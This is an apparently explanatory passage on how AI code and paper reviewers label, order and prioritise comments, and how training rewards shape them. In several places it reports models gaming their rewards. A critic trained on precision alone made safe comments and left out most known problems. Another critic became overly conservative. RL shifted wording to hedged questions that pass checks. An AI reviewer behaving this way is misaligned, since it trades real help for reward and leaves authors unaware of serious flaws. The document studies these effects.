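Some tools label their own comments. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 35,248 comments by the reviewer CodeRabbit on code written by five AI agents. CodeRabbit labelled about 36 per cent of the comments as potential issues, 29 per cent as suggestions to restructure working code, and 16 per cent as nitpicks. Most of the rest were diagnostic output and replies in conversations.

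Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't treat these labels as a scale from serious to trivial, and they point out that nobody has validated them. A "potential issue" might be a crash or a badly worded error message. The mix of labels also depends on which agent wrote the code. Suggestions to restructure made up 35.0 per cent of CodeRabbit's comments on code by Claude Code but 10.5 per cent of those on code by Copilot. The agents may write different kinds of code or work on different kinds of projects, so a change in the mix doesn't show that the reviewer has become better or worse at prioritising.

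Review tools also differ widely in how many comments they write. On pull requests by other companies' agents or other products, OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.9 comments and Amazon Q averaged 4.9. The two tools reviewed different pull requests, but part of the gap probably reflects their makers' choices.

### What developers read and fix

Atlassian, which makes the review tool Rovo Dev, studied which review comments lead to code changes. It used GPT-4.1 to classify about 4,000 comments from its own projects and 1,000 from open-source ones. In Atlassian's projects, developers resolved between 36 and 43 per cent of Rovo Dev's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved a smaller share of its design comments, which often call for broader changes or more discussion.

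Developers acted on comments about readability about as often as on comments about bugs. This doesn't mean they think the two are equally important, since renaming a variable takes seconds and fixing some bugs takes days. The categories are also too broad to show how developers treat the most serious findings. Atlassian puts security flaws in the same category, maintainability, as requests for better documentation.

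Atlassian concludes that tools should focus on the kinds of comments that developers resolve. This advice is reasonable for saving reviewers' time but risky for finding the worst problem, because a tool that follows it will comment less on design, and a flawed design can be the most serious problem in a change. Human reviewers at Atlassian wrote slightly more about design than Rovo Dev did, so the two may complement each other, as long as the humans don't start relying on the tool.

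Whether developers fix a problem also depends on whether they read about it. The best evidence on this comes from people reviewing code without AI. GitHub and similar sites list the changed files in alphabetical order. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), developers looked for two bugs in different files, and the researchers varied which file came first. The developers' odds of finding one of the bugs were 64 per cent lower when its file came last. If half of them would find that bug when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when its file came last. The position of the other bug made no difference.

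The same researchers found that files appearing later in real pull requests get fewer comments. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), which summarises the work, reports that this holds even after accounting for how many lines were added to each file.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for lasting effects of file order in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it. The rate was 56.7 per cent for files in first position and 61.5 per cent for files in thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause, because only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, and very large pull requests had higher rates in general.

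The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 per cent, so ten more files would lower them by about 60 per cent. This may be partly because large pull requests include many files with trivial changes.

Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Complicated files probably get more comments and have more bugs, so this doesn't mean reviewing is useless. But a long list of comments on a file isn't evidence that the file is now safe.

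These studies are about people reading code, and a list of AI comments may work differently because each comment points to a specific place in the code. But attention probably fades over a long list too. Qodo reports that developers who received many style suggestions began to ignore all the feedback. One view among the fifty senior reviewers Lu and colleagues consulted was that even a single false alarm can damage trust in a tool.

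AI reviewers also give developers more to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after it adopted its own AI reviewer. That is good if the extra comments are about real bugs, and it makes accurate severity labels more important.

### Whether the severity labels are accurate

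A correct severity label can make up for a comment's bad position, because a programmer who sees "High" on the ninth comment can read that one first. A wrong label does more harm than no label, because a programmer in a hurry may skip a serious problem marked "Low".

Copilot now labels each comment High, Medium or Low. GitHub announced these labels without explaining how Copilot chooses them or how often they are right. Anthropic defines its labels, but only broadly. "Important" covers any bug the programmer should fix before merging the change, so a bug that destroys customers' data and one that occasionally shows the wrong date can get the same label.

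Anthropic's third label, "Pre-existing", marks bugs that were in the program before the change. It appears alongside the severity levels but doesn't indicate severity. An old bug that leaks passwords is more urgent than most new bugs, but a programmer responsible only for the new code may take the label as permission to ignore the bug.

Teams also differ in what they count as serious. Anthropic's default settings are meant for software that customers already use, and the documentation suggests a much narrower definition of "Important" for a prototype. iCodeReviewer puts the most severe issues first, using either a scale set by the user or the model's own judgement. Peng and colleagues tested several parts of the system by removing them, but they didn't test the ordering. Developers on one team that used the tool accepted 84 per cent of its comments on C and C++ code, but this doesn't show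 whether the order or the labels had any effect.

Lu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a check against later incidents. Among cases where the costly fault had passed the nitpick filter, the tool's severity scores put it in the top three comments only about half the time. That is poor for a system whose users might read only the top three, but the model dates from 2024. Some of the higher-ranked comments may also have described serious bugs that did not cause a recorded incident. Newer models can still underestimate a dangerous bug, as GLM 5.3 did with the memory bug in curl.

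Benchmarks can also use severity labels in scoring. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts a critical finding four times as much as a medium one, a high finding twice as much, and a low finding half as much. Under these weights, eight low findings equal one critical finding, which few teams would accept if the critical finding were a bug that wiped their database.

Researchers already have most of what they need to test the labels directly. Pereira and colleagues' prompts asked the models to mark each comment high, medium or low, and every known bug in their benchmark has its own severity label. A model assigned the benchmark's labels, so experts would have to check them first, preferably several per bug because the developers in that study often disagreed. Records of real incidents, like Kuaishou's, would be better still. Researchers could count how many of the bugs that caused incidents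 had received the top label, and how many comments about harmless issues had also received it.

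## Training models to prioritise

Filters and severity labels work on comments that a model has already written, while training can change which comments it writes. Training needs a signal that shows which of two reviews is better. If that signal doesn't depend on how serious the problems are, the model will only learn by accident to put serious problems first.

### How a reward can favour nitpicks

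In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reviews of the same text, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring reviews more likely. A simple reward is one point per valid comment. If a paper has one fatal flaw and ten small faults, a review that raises only the small faults earns 10 points, while one that raises only the fatal flaw earns 1.

Making the fatal flaw worth more helps only if the difference is large enough. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* counts one critical finding as equal to eight low ones, so the ten nitpicks would still outscore the fatal flaw. The table's middle column gives the fatal flaw 20 points and each nitpick 1. The last column also subtracts 2 points per comment to account for the author's time.

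| Review | 1 point per valid comment | Weighted by severity | Weighted, minus 2 per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw only | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Ten nitpicks | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Fatal flaw, then ten nitpicks | 11 | 30 | 8 |
| Ten nitpicks, then fatal flaw | 11 | 30 | 8 |

Weighting comments by seriousness ranks a fatal flaw above minor problems, but a model can still raise its score by listing every minor problem. A penalty for each comment removes that incentive. A penalty without weighting would be no better, because if every comment earned 1 point and lost 2, an empty review would score highest.

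The last two reviews tie in every column, but an author would much rather read the first. To reward reviews for putting the fatal flaw first, a designer could deduct a point for each comment that comes before it, which would leave the first review at 8 points and cut the second to −2. Using nCPS alone as the reward wouldn't work, since a review containing only nitpicks gets full marks.

### Where the signal could come from

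All of these rewards depend on someone being able to identify the fatal flaw. The most direct method is to ask experts to rank reviews, but a ranking mixes the importance of the flaws with every other quality of the review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of two critiques of a program, one that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two quibbles and no mistakes. The paper's raters scored several qualities separately so that it would be clear what each critique did well.

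People may also prefer reviews for the wrong reasons. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used a small set of votes between pairs of reviews to estimate which kinds of sentence make people prefer a review. Criticism received the lowest possible weight. Taechoyotin and Acuna think this is because people see criticism as negative. A model trained on such votes could learn to criticise less.

Authors' replies are much easier to collect, because some conferences publish them by the thousand. In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 75,542 review comments from the ICLR 2024 conference with the authors' replies and had GPT-5 classify each reply. Authors had made a change or given a specific plan for one in response to 71.6 per cent of comments on writing and presentation, compared with 50.7 per cent of comments on experiments, evaluation, theory, novelty and reproducibility. Topic is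 only a rough guide to severity, but the difference suggests that authors act on small requests more readily than on large ones.

Wu and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing only comments on the same paper and topic. Their model therefore never learns whether a problem in the theory matters more than one in the writing, and the user has to choose the topic. Some bias towards easy requests may remain within a topic, since adding a table is easier than redesigning an experiment.

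*ActReview* (2026) uses replies differently, having GPT-5.4 read the author's reply and rewrite the reviewer's comment as a diagnosis with a concrete suggestion. This can make a comment more useful, but it doesn't help a model choose which problem to raise.

Agreement between reviewers is another possible signal, but most flaws are raised by only one reviewer. Planting faults avoids this problem and makes critiques easier for raters to compare. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were better.

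Feedback is meant to improve the work, so the most direct training signal is whether the work improves after revision. But *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic of maths answers based only on the solver's attempts before and after its feedback made the critic too conservative, so that it encouraged the solver to leave its answers unchanged.

The size of the improvement matters too. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the revised text is better, 0.5 if it is about the same and 0 if it is worse, so a revision that fixes two typos could earn as much as one that removes a fatal flaw. Another reward in the paper averages scores for six qualities of the critique, including importance, so a trivial comment with perfect marks for the other five would lose at most a sixth of its score.

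### How GoodPoint makes its training pairs

In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used authors' replies to train a model and agreement between reviewers to test it. They collected 19,534 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2026. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate comments, matched each comment with the author's reply, and labelled whether the author agreed with it and whether the author acted on it. A comment counts as successful if the author did both.

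"Action" includes deferring the point to future work, so a fatal flaw that the author admits and postpones gets the same label as a typo that the author corrects. Authors also agree with most comments, including 864 of the 1,000 in one test set. Some of that agreement may be tactical, because reviewers help decide whether to accept the paper.

The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Mun and colleagues first fine-tuned it on successful comments from about 6,000 papers. They then used preference training, which shows the model two outputs for the same paper and tells it which is better. The method, DPO, minimises this quantity:

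loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

Δ is the change in the logarithm of an output's probability since preference training began, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The model can therefore learn from a pair only about qualities in which the two outputs differ.

Some of GoodPoint's pairs contrast comments that authors accepted with comments they rejected. For the others, Mun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a paper's title and abstract and a successful comment, and had it make the comment worse in five ways. Each version spoiled one quality, making the comment generic, vague, inaccurate, non-essential or unsupportive. The qualities are based on the criteria from the study of feedback on history essays.

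GPT-5 mini made a comment non-essential by shifting its focus from a core problem to something peripheral, out of scope or stylistic. For the sleep summary, the original comment might be "Your recommendation does not follow from the survey, because students with evening jobs may both sleep less and study less." The non-essential version might be "Your recommendation should say which universities it is for."

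Mun and colleagues then had a model judge identify which quality each rewrite had spoiled. It recognised 96.9 per cent of the non-essential ones, and they discarded the rewrites it got wrong. They combined comments from all of a paper's reviewers into pairs of lists, with at least two more good comments in the better list than in the worse one.

These pairs can teach a model to prefer a substantial comment to an obviously trivial one. They are less likely to teach it to choose between two plausible problems, which is harder and more common in real reviews. The original comment may also be minor, because success was the only requirement for including it. When several reviewers made the same point, Mun and colleagues kept one version at random, so the model couldn't learn from the repetition that the point was important. None of the five kinds of damage changes the order of the comments.

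### What GoodPoint learned

Apart from the comment counts, the figures in this table come from five comments drawn at random from each model's review.

| Model | Comments per paper | Predicted success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.85 | 8.0% | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| GoodPoint, fine-tuned | 4.15 | 9.2% | 0.138 | 0.112 |
| GoodPoint, with preference training | 5.71 | 14.7% | 0.093 | 0.107 |
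| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.79 | 37.9% | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.72 | 45.8% | 0.130 | 0.165 |

Predicted success is the share of comments that pass a quality filter and that another model predicts the author will accept and act on. That model correctly predicted whether authors agreed with a comment 71.7 per cent of the time, on a test set where always guessing "agreed" would have been right 86.4 per cent of the time. The predicted rates also look too low, because real authors said they would act on 32.3 per cent of the comments from the untrained Qwen3-8B. Still, the predictions ranked the three models that authors assessed in the same order as the authors did.

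Precision and recall here are measured against consensus feedback, meaning points that several reviewers raised and the author accepted. Fine-tuning doubled the model's precision, to slightly above GPT-5.2's, and shortened its reviews from about 21 comments to 4, close to the human average of 5.66. Multiplying precision by length gives roughly 0.6 matching comments per review after fine-tuning, 1.4 before it and 2.7 for GPT-5.2. The fine-tuned model's reviews waste less of an author's time, but an author who reads everything would find more of the consensus points in the longer reviews.

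Because the comments are sampled at random, their order also has no effect on expected precision. Suppose a model writes 20 comments and puts the only three that match the consensus at the top. Five comments drawn at random will include 0.75 of the three on average, for a precision of 0.15. The first five would include all three, for a precision of 0.60. GPT-5.2's precision of 0.130 therefore doesn't show whether it ordered its comments well or badly. Sampling has little effect on the fine-tuned model's precision, because that model writes only about four comments.

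GPT-5 mini also scored how well comments focused on important scientific issues, on a scale from 1 to 5. GoodPoint reports a gain of about 0.7 on this measure for the fine-tuned model, before it was trained on any spoiled pairs. The improvement came from imitating comments that authors had accepted, so it isn't evidence that the spoiled pairs taught the model to prioritise. Preference training raised predicted success but lowered precision against the consensus. On papers from 2020 to 2025, the final model's precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's.

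In a more direct test, 13 authors, mostly PhD students, assessed comments on their own papers. They agreed with 58.1 per cent of the preference-trained model's comments and would act on 40.3 per cent. The figures were 41.5 and 32.3 per cent for the untrained model, and 72.3 and 56.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model's comments were significantly more specific and helpful than the untrained model's, but the differences between the two in agreement and action could be due to chance.

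The authors saw five randomly chosen comments from each model, one at a time and in shuffled order, and nobody asked them how serious each problem was. The results show that training made the comments more useful on average, but they don't show whether the model put the worst problem first. The study could have tested this by asking each author to name the paper's worst problem and then checking where it appeared in the full review.

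### OpenAI's code critics

OpenAI had faced the conflict between finding bugs and avoiding nitpicks two years earlier. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rank critiques of that code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train a critic, CriticGPT, to score well on it. They told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate and concise, contained no nitpicks and included every clear and severe issue. Severity therefore affected the reward through the contractors' judgement, but the contractors did not rate the order of the comments separately.

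Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious, so its comments were more often right but it missed more. To adjust the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

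For example, suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.5 and criticises five. The shorter critique ranks higher with a modifier of 0, but the longer one ranks higher, by 2.5 to 2.4, with a modifier of 0.2. The modifier adds a bonus for each comment to compensate for the critic's caution, whereas the earlier example applied a penalty. The bonus is the same for every comment, so a comment's seriousness affects the total only through the reward model's score.

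OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks. CriticGPT still raised many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than human reviewers did.

OpenAI later trained a reviewer for its coding system, Codex, and chose to accept missing some bugs in exchange for fewer bad comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, define the value of a comment as

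P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A reward for correctness alone would favour a comment about a near-certain typo over one about a suspected bug, even when the comment about the bug would save far more time. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug has a 30 per cent chance of being real and would take 600 minutes to clean up, the comment about it saves an average of 180 − 5 − 7, or 168 minutes. The comment about the typo loses about 4 minutes on average if the typo is 99 per cent certain to be real but fixing it would save only one minute.

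The formula combines a weight for severity with a penalty for each comment, and sorting comments by it would put the most valuable first. Trębacz and colleagues present it as the reviewer's aim but don't say they used it directly as a reward. They report that authors change their code after 52.7 per cent of the comments, a figure that doesn't distinguish quick fixes from serious ones.

### Rewards for reviewers of papers

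Taechoyotin and Acuna wanted to correct shallow reviews and excessive praise, but their training reward could encourage praise. They calculate the share of a review's sentences that contain each of eight features, including criticism, suggestions and praise, then add these shares to a measure of how closely the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. When the weights are equal, a sentence of praise raises the reward as much as a sentence of criticism. After training with equal weights, 47 per cent of the model's sentences contained praise and 27 per cent contained criticism.

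One of the eight categories, "importance and relevance", covers remarks about the significance of the work, not the severity of its problems. Another version based its weights on the votes between reviews, and nearly all the weight went to overlap in wording. Its reviews became long and repetitive.

Other rewards account for severity less directly. The reward in *ReviewRL* (2025) combines the consistency of the model's rating of the paper, the format of the review, and a model's judgement of its quality. *ProReviewer* also rewards accurate ratings, and later in training adds a model's judgement of technical depth and of how well the review draws on the paper. To predict a rating, a model has to weigh a paper's flaws to some extent, but it can get the rating right and still open the review with a minor flaw. *REM-CTX* (2026) gives equal weight to overall quality, format, and how well the review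 reflects the paper's figures and information about its novelty.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made severity an explicit part of the reward. GPT-5.4 assessed 23,215 comments on 989 ICLR papers. A comment counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims. Only about half of the comments with correct premises raised a concern that serious.

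The reward is the F1 score, which combines the review's precision with its recall of the known good comments:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose six of a review's eight comments are good, and they cover half of the known good comments. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.60. Adding two nitpicks lowers precision to 0.60 and F1 to 0.55, so padding lowers the reward even without an explicit penalty per comment. But severity counts only as a threshold, so a moderate concern raises the reward as much as a fatal one. The order of the comments also makes no difference.

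| System | What the reward measures | Severity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractors' rankings | Through the contractors' judgement | No separate score |
| REMOR | Kinds of sentence, overlap with the paper | No | No |
| *ReviewRL* | Rating, format, judged quality | Indirectly | No separate score |
| *REM-CTX* | Quality, figures, novelty, format | No separate score | No separate score |
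| *ProReviewer* | Rating, depth, use of the paper | Indirectly | No separate score |
| PaperCritic | Precision and recall of good comments | As a threshold | No |

### What PaperCritic learned

With this reward, PaperCritic, a model with 4 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 45.1 per cent, up from 11.2 before any training. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. Both models wrote about eight comments per paper, and 47 per cent of PaperCritic's were good, compared with 29 per cent of Opus 5's. Opus 5 covered 74 per cent of the known good comments, while PaperCritic covered 51 per cent. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the comments instead of GPT-5.4, Opus 5's lead in coverage shrank to 54 per cent against 50.

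When Ryu and colleagues rewarded precision alone, precision rose to 65 per cent and recall fell to 10 per cent. The model had learned to make safe comments and leave out most of the known problems.

Removing the severity test from the reward raised precision from 47 to 53 per cent and lowered recall from 51 to 35 per cent. Precision still counted only comments serious enough to pass the test, so including the test in the reward wasn't what made the comments serious. The model had already been fine-tuned on serious comments only, and the recall part of the reward still used them as its standard.

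Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding each comment separately. A comment with a false premise scored −1, and a correct but minor one scored −0.25. A serious comment scored 1 if it matched a known good comment that the review hadn't yet covered, but only 0.1 if it matched none. Ten minor comments would therefore score −2.5 in total. But a comment on a fatal flaw that every earlier reviewer had missed would score a tenth as much as one on a known, moderate flaw. The model trained this way reached an F1 of 37.1.

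Reinforcement learning also changed how the model worded its criticism. None of the fine-tuned model's comments contained the phrase "can you", but 72 per cent did after reinforcement learning. Comments with this phrase were more likely to pass the check for false premises, perhaps because asking for evidence asserts less than claiming it is missing. However, an author may not realise that a polite question concerns a potentially fatal flaw in the paper.

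There is some evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of text. On 100 damaged stories from StoryFeedback, 90 per cent of the trained model's reviews addressed the biggest problem, compared with 78 per cent of the untrained model's. However, GPT-5.4 judged each review's whole list of comments, so the relevant comment could be anywhere in it.

In a small comparison of PaperCritic and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seven experts each chose the five best comments from the two models' reviews of one paper. PaperCritic wrote 19 of the 35 chosen comments, or 54 per cent. It had probably written about 52 per cent of all the comments in those reviews, so choosing at random would have given almost the same result.

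Ryu and colleagues ordered the comments in PaperCritic's training examples for variety, alternating between claims so that the model wouldn't spend the whole review on one of them. A serious second objection to the main claim could therefore come after a moderate objection to a lesser one.

The same data could be used to train a model to put the most serious comments first. Ryu and colleagues already have a severity score from 0 to 3 for each comment. A preference pair could consist of one paper's comments sorted from most to least severe and the same comments shuffled. The two lists would differ only in order, so the model could not learn to prefer one for its content. Experts agree only moderately about severity (their scores had a correlation of 0.56), so it would be safest to start with papers that have one comment scored 3 and several scored 0 or 1.
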